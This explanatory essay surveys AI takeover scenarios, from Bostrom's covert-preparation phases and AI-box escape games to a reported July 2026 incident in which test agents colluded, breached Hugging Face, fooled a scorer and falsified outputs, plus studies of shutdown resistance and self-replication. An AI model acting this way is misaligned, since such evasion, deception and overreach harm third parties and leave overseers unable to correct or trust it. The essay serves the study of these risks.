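# How a superhuman AI might come to dominate humanity: the main scenarios and their plausibility

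## What an AI takeover is and how the scenarios developed

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems, rather than any humans, hold the power to decide humanity's future. It differs from a human takeover, in which a person or small group uses powerful AI to seize control from everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists the two as separate dangers. An AI takeover need not involve deaths, robots or open fighting, and in some versions no one could identify the day it happened. The idea is old in fiction, and as a serious forecast it goes back at least to the early 1960s. Mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers have since developed several quite different accounts of how control might pass from people to machines.

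Most of these accounts use the same few terms. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and research. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run one or many copies of it. An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Disempowerment is the loss of humans' ability to shape their own future, whether or not anyone dies. A pathway is a sequence of steps by which an AI might gain control.

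An AI can "aim" at something, in the sense used here, without having an inner life. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrates this in the Cold Takes essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (2022) with the chess computer Deep Blue, which calculated where each move might lead and favoured the moves that fitted a plan ending in checkmate. We can say that it aimed at checkmate without supposing that it desired anything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat.

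### Gaining power and taking it away

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), by the philosopher Adam Bales, shows that humans don't necessarily lose power when AI systems gain it, because "power" has two meanings. Power over someone is, roughly, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power to act is the capacity to do a wide range of things. When one party holds illegitimate power over another, the other loses by definition, but both can gain power to act. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, grows rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients. Writers who predict that AI systems will seek power mean things like money, technology and computing, which help with nearly any purpose and so give power to act. The argument that humans will lose power as a result is invalid as it stands, because it switches from power to act to power over people.

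The argument needs further claims to succeed. An AI might seek power over humans to use their labour or to stop them from interfering, but this would only benefit an AI within a certain range of ability. A weak AI couldn't get such power, and a very strong one would have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human anger. Bales calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone, and whether it exists is an open question. Even within it, force may be the worse option. Humans would retaliate, with help from whatever AI systems they still controlled, and nations often do better by trading for what they want than by fighting for it.

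The other repair concerns resources. An AI that acquires enough land, energy or factories could leave humans too little to live on, without giving anyone an order. This requires the AI's demand for resources to have no natural limit, but it doesn't require a Goldilocks zone. But a scenario in which an AI recruits human helpers does fall inside the zone, at least while the AI still needs them, so anyone proposing such a scenario has to explain why the helpers get a bad bargain in the end.

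Bales also distinguishes three ways of losing. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. A good basketball coach has power over the team but does not dominate it, because the team consents and benefits. Incapacitation is the loss of the means to build a decent life. Disenfranchisement, the subject of most writing on takeover, is the loss of humanity's influence over where civilisation goes. These losses need not occur together. For example, humans might keep most of the Earth's resources and live well on them while AI systems run the rest of the Milky Way. Humanity would then have no say in nearly everything civilisation does, but Bales leaves it partly open whether to call that disempowerment.

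Bales's paper closes with ten claims that the case for takeover draws on. Four concern goals: some AI systems will be goal-driven, some of their goals will be very broad in scope, humans won't control those goals well enough, and the goals will give the systems reasons to seek power. Three concern success: such systems will be much more capable than humans at relevant tasks, they will outnumber humans, and humans will voluntarily hand them a good deal of power. The other three are that the Goldilocks zone exists, that force has an advantage over trade, and that AI systems will gain power to act in settings where this comes at humans' expense. Humans could lose out badly even if not all the claims hold. Bales grants that the case for disempowerment is fairly strong if the strongest claims hold, but he finds the existing arguments for them speculative and regards the matter as unsettled.

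He deliberately counts only cases in which AI systems actively seize power, and excludes those in which the world has simply grown too complex for humans to steer. The broader definition at the start of this section also includes those cases if AI systems end up making the decisions.

### Why almost any aim could favour power

An AI might seek power as a means to some other goal. Karnofsky gives the example of an assistant that has a web browser and limited permission to pay from its user's bank account, and is told to buy a great TV for a great price. More money, influence over the seller or extra computing power to search for offers would all widen its choice, and if someone switches it off halfway, it won't get the TV. The same intermediate steps would help if the goal were proving theorems or making profits for a company. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the way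 very different goals favour the same means, above all gathering resources and staying switched on. For a capable enough system, the reasoning extends to control of the whole world, since that would be useful for almost any goal.

The scenarios assume that an AI would seek power, and researchers dispute this premise. Whether it would depends largely on how limited its goal is. A trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, at any time and by any means, has a use for every extra resource. A system whose goal is to advise on one trade within the next minute has almost no use for more resources. Bales considers it an open empirical question which kind developers will end up with, though he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. Prominent researchers also disagree about the danger as a whole. Yann LeCun has called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously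 ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, take it seriously.

Karnofsky's version also openly assumes that companies race ahead, train their systems by trial and error, and take no specific measures against the problem. He thinks disaster is likely under those conditions, but his claim doesn't cover a developer who takes good precautions.

### From Good to Karnofsky

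In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British mathematician I. J. Good thought that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Building one with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to advance explosively at that point. He noted that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for instance by growing larger. He also imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to merge, which he cheerfully presented as a possible route to world government.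 He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

Three years later Good gave the idea its best-known form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", as quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still, and the result would be what Good called an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit that condition, but an account of his life in Gizmodo includes it. Yet the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim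 that human survival depends on building one early. Good described how a machine might get far ahead of people but said almost nothing about how it would use that lead to take control.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described how an AI might take over in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes his sequence in four phases. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly good at helping to improve itself. Second, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, which leads to the intelligence explosion Good described. Third, the AI prepares covertly by working out a robust long-term plan, behaving cooperatively and, if necessary, escaping human control. Fourth, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing humans at the outset to remove opposition.

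Bostrom listed six abilities, which he called superpowers, that would matter most to an AI on this course:

- Intelligence amplification, for improving its own intelligence.
- Strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation, for gaining support and getting out from under human control.
- Hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again for escape.
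- Technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity, for earning the money that the rest requires.

The bar is high. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do in that area, all together. On the other hand an AI wouldn't have to start with all six, because a strong enough talent for AI research could produce the others. An AI that got this far would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough that no one else could prevent its holder from taking control. (The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in a review that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power.)

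During the covert phase, an AI that is waiting for a chance to seize power looks the same from the outside as one that is well behaved, so a clean record in testing is less reassuring than it would be for a bridge or a drug. This also makes the scenario hard to check. If good behaviour doesn't count against it, even though misbehaviour counts in its favour, then the evidence has to come from something other than everyday behaviour.

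Does any of this require superintelligence? Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), also on Cold Takes, that it doesn't, since a great many AIs of roughly human ability would be enough. His starting point is that training a model costs far more computation than running it. Whoever has just trained the first human-level AI therefore owns the hardware to run an enormous number of copies. With figures adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes 10³⁰ elementary operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for running one copy. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so:

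copies running for one year = 10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million

That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a minimum, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research how to run more copies on the same chips.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. If one copy takes ten times as much computation to run, which is the central estimate in Cotra's report, the same training run yields about 30 million copies. That would still be a very large workforce, but it would not yet rival humanity in numbers, so the argument depends more on later growth. Bales's claim that AI systems will outnumber humans also depends on this growth.

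A more serious question is whether the copies would act together. Karnofsky supposes that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether the AIs would win. He says little about how they would coordinate, beyond a footnote suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other. He also relies on coordination to answer the usual objections. One is that rival companies and governments would each have AIs and so keep one another in check. He replies that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs on every side cooperate against humans. Another is that people would see warning signs. He replies that rebellions give warnings too and still move quickly once the rebels see a chance of success. Both replies are reasonable if one grants the supposition, but much weaker if one doesn't.

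Karnofsky takes seriously the obvious objection that humans could unplug the servers. His AIs would need their own property where humans couldn't shut them down, which they might get through human allies or by faking their work on a company's machines. He thinks restricting AI to a small share of the world's computers wouldn't remove the danger either, because the unused hardware would be what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder", and one AI that broke into enough of it could start to multiply. Karnofsky describes this part of the essay as "necessarily speculative".

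Bostrom's and Karnofsky's scenarios both end with an attack. In a newer group of scenarios, humans lose control gradually, without an attack. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these newer scenarios for neglecting how technology becomes embedded in society.

### Sorting the scenarios

By 2021 there were so many of these scenarios that readers had trouble saying how they differed. The researchers Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin compared seven of them and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart.

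Takeover scenarios differ in whether AI abilities jump suddenly, much faster than past progress would suggest, or climb gradually. They also differ in whether one AI takes over or many do. The speed does not determine the number. In Bostrom's classic fast scenario, a single AI races ahead. Andrew Critch has described another fast scenario, in which several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth among themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo has described a gradual one in which a single AI eventually pulls away from the rest.

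The remaining variable is the kind of misalignment. In outer misalignment, the developers train the system for the wrong goal and it learns that goal. For example, they reward a fall in reported crime and get a system that suppresses reports. In inner misalignment, the system learns a different goal from the one the developers rewarded. If a single AI races ahead, the distinction may hardly affect how events unfold. It matters more in gradual scenarios, because a system that aims for good figures will keep them looking good for a long time.

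Six pathways recur in the literature. Their places in the table are approximate because most have more than one version.

| Pathway | Speed | One system or many | Kind of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape to the internet | Usually fast | One | Either |
| Survival and copying online | Fast or gradual | One model in many copies | Either |
| Persuasive agents that spread | Gradual | Many | Fits neither well |
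| Alliances with human factions | Fast or gradual | One or several, with human partners | Either |
| Control gained inside an AI company | Usually fast | One model in many copies | Mostly inner |
| Gradual handover | Gradual | Many | Mostly outer |

Two of the columns don't fit every case neatly. A persona, a character that a model plays because of the text it has read, can have an aim that training never put into the weights, and neither kind of misalignment quite covers that. Counting systems is also hard when one set of weights runs in a million places. Good wrote in 1962 that if machines communicate closely enough, whether there is one of them or several becomes a matter of definition.

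### Scenarios as evidence

If a scenario lays out the steps from an AI's starting position to control, and each step is possible in practice, it largely answers the objection "I can't see how it would ever do that." *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also requires an argument to identify the mechanisms that could enable each transition and those that could prevent it, which it calls a pathway-and-barrier approach. The paper is about extinction, which is the hardest outcome to argue for because people live scattered across the planet and some would adapt even to a global disaster. A takeover can leave people alive. Survivors with no realistic way to win back control would still have lost their future, so the argument has to explain why the ordinary means of correction (elections, courts, the off switch) would fail.

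Describing a scenario in detail also makes its assumptions easier to see. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the case into six numbered claims, so critics can say which one they reject. Clarke and Martin's comparison of fast and gradual scenarios also showed that the fast ones assume an AI with extraordinary abilities, while the gradual ones need a reason why people would keep deploying dangerous systems for years.

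None of the scenarios comes with a probability, however. Adding detail tends to make a story more convincing but less likely, because every extra step is one more thing that has to go right for the AI. If a pathway has five steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier steps have succeeded, the whole pathway has about a 33% chance. Having more pathways makes a takeover more likely. With six independent pathways at 5% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%. These figures are invented, and real pathways wouldn't be independent, since one good defence or one flaw in training could affect all of them. Carlsmith does put numbers on his six claims, but they express his own judgement, and he calls the resulting estimate "highly-unstable".

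## Escape from an isolated computer

The oldest of the six pathways has few steps. Developers build a superintelligence they don't trust, so they keep it on a computer with no network connection, where a human keeper talks to it through a text screen. The AI escapes either by persuading the keeper to connect it or by exploiting a technical flaw its builders overlooked, for instance by making the computer's hardware emit coded signals to a sympathiser outside. It then copies itself to other computers and prepares in secret, as in the third phase of Bostrom's sequence.

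Keeping a superintelligent AI on an isolated computer is appealing because it seems to limit the harm the AI could do, whatever its goals. That matters because nobody knows how to guarantee that a superintelligence will have the right goals. The approach works only if the AI can't escape, and for many years the best-known evidence on whether it could came from a role-playing game.

### The AI-box games

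Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, offered to role-play the scenario with anyone who said they could always refuse to let the AI out. One player plays the AI and the other the gatekeeper, and they talk by text chat for at least two hours. A later player summarizes the rules in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*. The AI wins if the gatekeeper types the phrase that releases it, and the gatekeeper wins by holding out for the full time. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a trick doesn't count. The AI player may make threats within the story but can't offer real bribes or threaten real harm, and the gatekeeper has to keep talking.

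Yudkowsky played the AI twice in 2002, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. He promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they held out, but both let him out. Hal Finney, a member of the same mailing list, was amazed that two hours could change a firmly committed mind. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) that the game against McFadzean had actually taken around four hours. People then began to offer him stakes in the thousands of dollars. By his own account, quoted in a critical wiki article, *AI-box experiment*, he played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and stopped because he "didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose".

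Nobody outside the games knows what Yudkowsky said, because the players publish only the result. He defended this in July 2002, arguing that readers of a transcript would tell themselves they wouldn't have fallen for it. The wiki article objects that the secrecy is contrary to scientific method, and as far as evidence goes the objection is right. Without the transcripts, we can't tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to a brilliant argument about AI or decided that a surprising result would make people take the danger more seriously. In the second case, we would learn nothing about a real gatekeeper.

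Three wins in five games is also a small sample, consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even that range assumes that the gatekeepers were a random sample, but they volunteered. Other people's games haven't settled the question. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, a player called Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Some players have published transcripts, but most of these seem to be of games that the gatekeeper won.

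The games support the modest claim that some people who expect to refuse will change their minds within an afternoon, even when they are offered nothing real. That is enough to refute "I can always just say no" as a general rule. The games provide little evidence about how a trained keeper would respond with colleagues, a procedure and permission to walk away. But a real superintelligence would have advantages that the rules denied to Yudkowsky, such as months of conversation and a cure for the keeper's sick child. Researchers have since measured machine persuasion directly, and those experiments are much better evidence than the games.

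### An AI that only answers questions

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a less drastic form of confinement in *Thinking Inside the Box*. Their "Oracle AI" acts on the world only by answering questions. People could ask it how to treat a disease, for example, and then decide for themselves what to do. The paper reviews various ways of controlling such a system and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

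An oracle can still affect the world because people act on its answers. If its keepers completely understand a drug recipe it gives them, they may not have needed a superintelligence to find it. If they make the drug without that understanding, the AI has acted on the world through them. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes an AI-box game in which the player, as the AI, designed nanobots that ended up in the atmosphere after the gatekeeper's engineers had checked them. The player thought this would be as good as an escape in real life, but it didn't count under Yudkowsky's rules.

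An AI's keepers could make it safer by limiting what it can output, but this would make it less useful in rough proportion. An oracle that may only answer yes or no transmits one bit per answer, so 20 answers can pick out one of 2²⁰, or about a million, possible messages. That is far too little information for a persuasive speech or a hidden program, but also too little for the design of a drug. In the extreme case, a machine that nobody consults is perfectly safe but has no use.

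The proportion isn't exact, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote it. But people would also want a superintelligence's help with business strategies and peace plans, which can't be checked this way.

### How practice overtook the debate

AI companies built agents rather than oracles, because customers want systems that order goods, fix software and look things up. An agent can do very little of that without the internet, so developers connect it on purpose, and it does not have to persuade a human keeper to give it access.

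Even test computers tend to have some link to the outside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company disables internet access for some training and testing tasks, but still gave the models a way to install software packages. A model, like a programmer, can't show much of what it can do without other people's software.

The old scenario also did not separate what an AI can reach from where it runs, because isolating the computer restricted both. Today an agent can work on websites all over the world while its weights stay in the developer's data centre, where the developer can stop it. An agent that breaks through the limits on its access has therefore not necessarily escaped its owner. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports a similar distinction by the writer Samuel Hammond, between an AI that merely misbehaves and a true "rogue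 AI", which has left its servers and is acting to evade human control.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff made the connection the next day, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July.

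*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the fullest outside account, by METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages without permission and helped one another cheat on a test of hacking ability. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were separate runs of a few models, mainly one internal research model, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and had no mandate to judge the company's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in.

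On one reading, the incident shows that containment has already failed against a model well short of superintelligence. The main model was comparable in scale to one OpenAI was selling to the public, yet it got out of an environment the company had tested and validated. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR counted 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

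The opposing reading emphasizes the test conditions. OpenAI (2026) had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks to measure the most they could do, and had left out protections that its customers' versions have. The company later reran this kind of test and found that adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that its existing system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests.

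These are good reasons to expect fewer such incidents among ordinary users, but they are a much weaker defence of the sealed computer. Refusals and instructions affect what a model is inclined to do, while a seal is supposed to hold regardless of the model's inclinations. The test left those inclinations unchecked, so it was a fair trial of the seal, which failed. The same condition will also recur, because developers have to lower a new model's safeguards to measure its limits. Beth Barnes of METR thinks OpenAI deserves credit for running such tests at all, since it could have skipped them and reported that it had found nothing alarming.

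The agents were pursuing a test score, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they sought power over anyone. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Every time it issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the effect. According to Greenblatt, within four hours agents had found a general way to get the test's answers. They went on for days because they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating, and they most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They gained nothing from this, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

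However, OpenAI found that some agents went beyond this narrow aim. They stopped working on their own tasks and collected access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group, which is a small real case of instrumental convergence. But one agent looked at what the rest were doing, called it "clearly unethical" and took no part. Another held back because it had no permission to harm real systems, then proceeded after a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few words from one AI agent were enough to persuade another, whereas Yudkowsky's games involved an AI persuading a human.

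It is also unclear whether Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, as OpenAI's statement of 21 July said. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company removed the attacker's foothold and found no tampering with its public models. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues instead that the agents succeeded completely and left, and that Hugging Face worked out afterwards what had happened. The published dates don't settle the question. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and the attack ended that Monday. It also reported that the agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and that serious alerts now reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. Either way, the defenders were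 too late to protect several credentials and a limited set of internal data. But "succeeded completely" is too strong, because the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He may well be right about the tone, but a publicity stunt would not easily explain why the victim announced the break-in first and reported it to the police, or why OpenAI then held back its largest planned training run. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* responds to other critics, who say that a statistical system has no intentions. That is a reasonable point about words, but a system can succeed at a task without intentions, as Deep Blue did at chess.

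Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warns his own side against taking the incident as proof that current methods of alignment training don't work, as many people did. He suspects that OpenAI had not applied any of these methods to some of the models involved, in which case the incident couldn't show that they fail. Astral Codex Ten points out that he was guessing, and Shlegeris also said he wasn't sure such training would have prevented the incident.

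### Could a test score be reason enough to take over?

Some AI safety researchers argue that a model which only wants a high score could be dangerous. They describe a pattern called score-seeking, in which a model pursues a high score from whatever is grading its current actions, regardless of instructions, side effects or later consequences. In their view, the score is never quite secure while humans are in charge, because humans can change the grader, correct the score or switch the model off. A weak model can do nothing about this, but for a sufficiently capable one, the most reliable way to get a high score would be to take control away from humans and enforce the score itself. It would do this even if humans would gladly have given it that score.

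The incident supports part of this argument. The agents broke through one real defence after another to get a mark, and if a stronger model found society's defences equally weak, it might break through them just as readily. The incident also weakens one reason to doubt that trained systems would ever attempt a takeover, which is that a takeover would be unlike anything they had done in training. OpenAI presumably never rewarded a model for breaking into another company, but its models did so.

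The step from seeking a high score to seeking control is still an inference. No agent in July tried to gain control over the people who ran the test, or is known to have considered it. A score-seeker's goal may also be over within hours, like that of Bales's AI that advises on a single trade within the next minute. Takeover is a slow and risky way to improve a score that is due so soon. The model would have to care about its score over a long period, or find takeover easy enough to complete in a short one. The researchers who make the argument accept that it needs a more capable model than the usual scenario of a patient, scheming AI. They add that score-seekers would probably give more warning, because they care less about anyone finding out afterwards.

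The point about novelty is also weaker than it looks, because this was a hacking test. When OpenAI reviewed the training, it found that one run had rewarded models for probing the systems around them, and that they did so increasingly as the run went on. Reaching another company's servers went much further than that, but training had already encouraged behavior in that direction.

Score-seeking may not even be the right description of all the agents. Greenblatt reports that some of them deliberately ended their own attempts early to gather information for the rest. An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to do that. This matters for safety, because developers hope to use copies of a model to watch other copies. A selfish score-seeker would report a cheating colleague if reporting earned it a good mark, but agents that make sacrifices for one another might keep quiet. The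 July agents did falsify records. More than 7% of the transcripts contained a deliberately false output, though the ones that the investigators saw were small trials and easy to notice. The target was nearly always the automatic scorer, and agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. (Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks that agents with slightly different aims could have gone much further inside the company.)

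### Why nobody simply unplugs the machine

OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July 2026, and later deactivated the main model and encrypted it. There is no report that any agent resisted. As far as published accounts show, the weights never left the company, so switching off its own runs was enough to stop the agents.

An agent first got unauthorised internet access on 26 May, but no run was stopped until 54 days later. One of OpenAI's teams noticed such access before the end of May. Early in July the agents caused an outage, and the security staff opened an incident, closed some of the gaps and let the tests resume. The people in charge of that response didn't know that the agents were communicating with one another or how much it mattered. An off switch is of little use until someone knows there is a reason to press it, and by the time someone did, agents had full administrator access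 to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

A shutdown also costs money. Axios reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and that much of its other research was still on hold in August. A company in a race will want to be fairly sure there is a problem before it stops work, and early signs are rarely clear. OpenAI has tried to shift the burden of proof by telling staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

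These agents did very little to stay hidden from people. A more capable and patient AI would have every reason to look harmless until people could no longer switch it off, and in experiments by Palisade Research, some models have prevented their own shutdown despite explicit instructions to allow it. Unplugging an AI also requires control of the computer it runs on. The psychologist Robert Epstein predicted in *Wired* in 1995, in a passage archived by Elon University, that copies of a true AI would spread through the network and that there would be "no way to turn them off". For that to happen, an AI would have to get its weights out of the building and find somewhere else to run.

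## Surviving and spreading on the internet alone

An AI that has copied its weights off its developer's computers still needs chips to run on, and it must either pay to rent them or break into other people's. It needs copies in several places, because the owner of a computer can shut that computer down. It also needs to stay unnoticed, at least until it has so many copies that losing a few hardly matters. The central skill is self-replication, in which an AI sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help.

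These needs conflict. A larger population can earn more but leaves more traces. The most powerful chips are in data centres whose owners monitor users, and most unmonitored devices are too weak to run a good model. There is now decent evidence that AI systems can meet several of these needs one at a time, but very little evidence that a single system could meet them all for months.

### The story of Sable

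The best-known full-length example comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). In it, a fictional company, Galvanic, builds a model called Sable. Sable has a long-term memory, reasons in a form that people can't read, and thinks better the more chips it has. Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to work on famous mathematics problems. During the night, Sable works out that it would get more of what it wants without Galvanic in charge, and it keeps this to itself.

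Galvanic then rents Sable out to businesses, and many copies are soon working with access to the outside world. Sable copies its weights to outside computers, steals money and uses it to run copies that Galvanic doesn't know about. It hires and manipulates people and hinders rival AI projects. Eventually it releases an engineered disease that leaves humanity dependent on AI for treatments. For most of the story it avoids building a smarter successor, because it can't be sure that the successor would share its aims.

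Yudkowsky and Soares don't present the details of their story as a forecast. They argue that a person can predict losing to a strong chess program without being able to predict its moves. That is true of chess, but the argument makes the story hard to criticise, because its defenders can replace any step that fails. Reviewers have mostly attacked the beginning of the story. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Astral Codex Ten, found it hard to believe that a new technique would make Sable far more capable almost overnight. Clara Collier objected in the magazine *Asterisk* that the book relies on such a sudden leap without properly arguing for it.

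Neither objection applies to the middle of the story, where Sable pays for chips with stolen money, but the speed of the leap matters there too. Sable survives easily on the internet largely because nobody knows to look for it. If abilities climb gradually, weaker AIs will probably try the same thing first and fail. Companies and police will then have had practice, and they will have AI systems nearly as good as Sable to help them search.

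### METR's analysis of rogue populations

METR examined this middle stage of a takeover in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), without assuming a superintelligence. In its scenario, somebody steals, leaks or publishes the weights of a capable model, and agents running on those weights then earn money, buy chips, multiply and evade shutdown.

METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents. It considered one source of income, email fraud in which criminals pose as a firm's boss or supplier to redirect a payment. Agents that captured 5% of this fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could buy chips through shell companies, or buy gaming chips from ordinary shops. To avoid a shutdown, they could spread across many small, hidden clusters of computers. The section on stopping an attempt covers how well people could find and close these clusters.

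Even if there is "no decisive barrier", several partial barriers can add up to a decisive one. METR's researchers disagreed about whether a rogue population would ever reach a dangerous size, and METR later gave the question lower priority. Competition is one good reason for doubt. Law-abiding companies would have equally good models and vastly more chips, so even a successful rogue population might remain a small and hunted part of the AI economy.

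AI companies also came to treat replication as less of a warning sign, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Anthropic's safety policy at first required stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate autonomously. Anthropic reduced this to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped replication from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that doesn't delay a release. Models got much better at replicating between 2024 and 2026.

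### Copying in the laboratory

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) divided the problem into 20 families of tasks in *RepliBench*. They cover obtaining model weights, installing them on new computers, acquiring money or chips, and keeping access for a long time. AISI tested seven leading models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the families, and above 50% on the hardest versions of 9.

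That score is generous, because a model had ten attempts at each task and needed only one success. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This may be the right measure for a rogue AI when failures have no consequences, as when it fills in a web form, but it is the wrong one when a single failure alerts a security team.

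Every model completely failed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching identity card good enough to fool a simple version of the checks that banks make on new customers. The cards tended to be crude drawings. AISI concluded that a rogue AI would struggle to use ordinary financial services without human helpers. But it also expected scores to improve substantially as image generators got better, so this barrier may already have weakened. According to AISI, a model that fails the individual tasks probably can't replicate in the wild, but one that passes them all might still be unable to combine them.

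In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole sequence at once. The model had to plan and carry out the copying without human help, onto a simulated machine that it could already access. Air and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open model, succeeded 70% of the time.

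An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, compared these two studies and called the evidence on replication speculative and conflicting. It rated the Fudan result as weak evidence for the ability and RepliBench as weak evidence against it. The results conflict mostly because the studies tested different things. Fudan's researchers gave the model access to the second machine, while AISI also tested whether models could handle the money, defences and paperwork involved. Copying was easy for a model that already had access, but getting and keeping access is difficult. As the review rightly says, neither study showed replication continuing past realistic obstacles.

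Air and colleagues at Palisade Research removed the free access. They put an agent on one simulated machine and told it to break into another and install a working copy of a model there. The prompt named the target. Each target had one planted, easily exploited weakness and no other defences. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of the 36 runs in which it didn't refuse, or 81%. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36, or 6%. The samples are small, but the plausible ranges (about 65% to 90% for the newer model and 2% to 18% for the older) are far apart. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4 in seven months.

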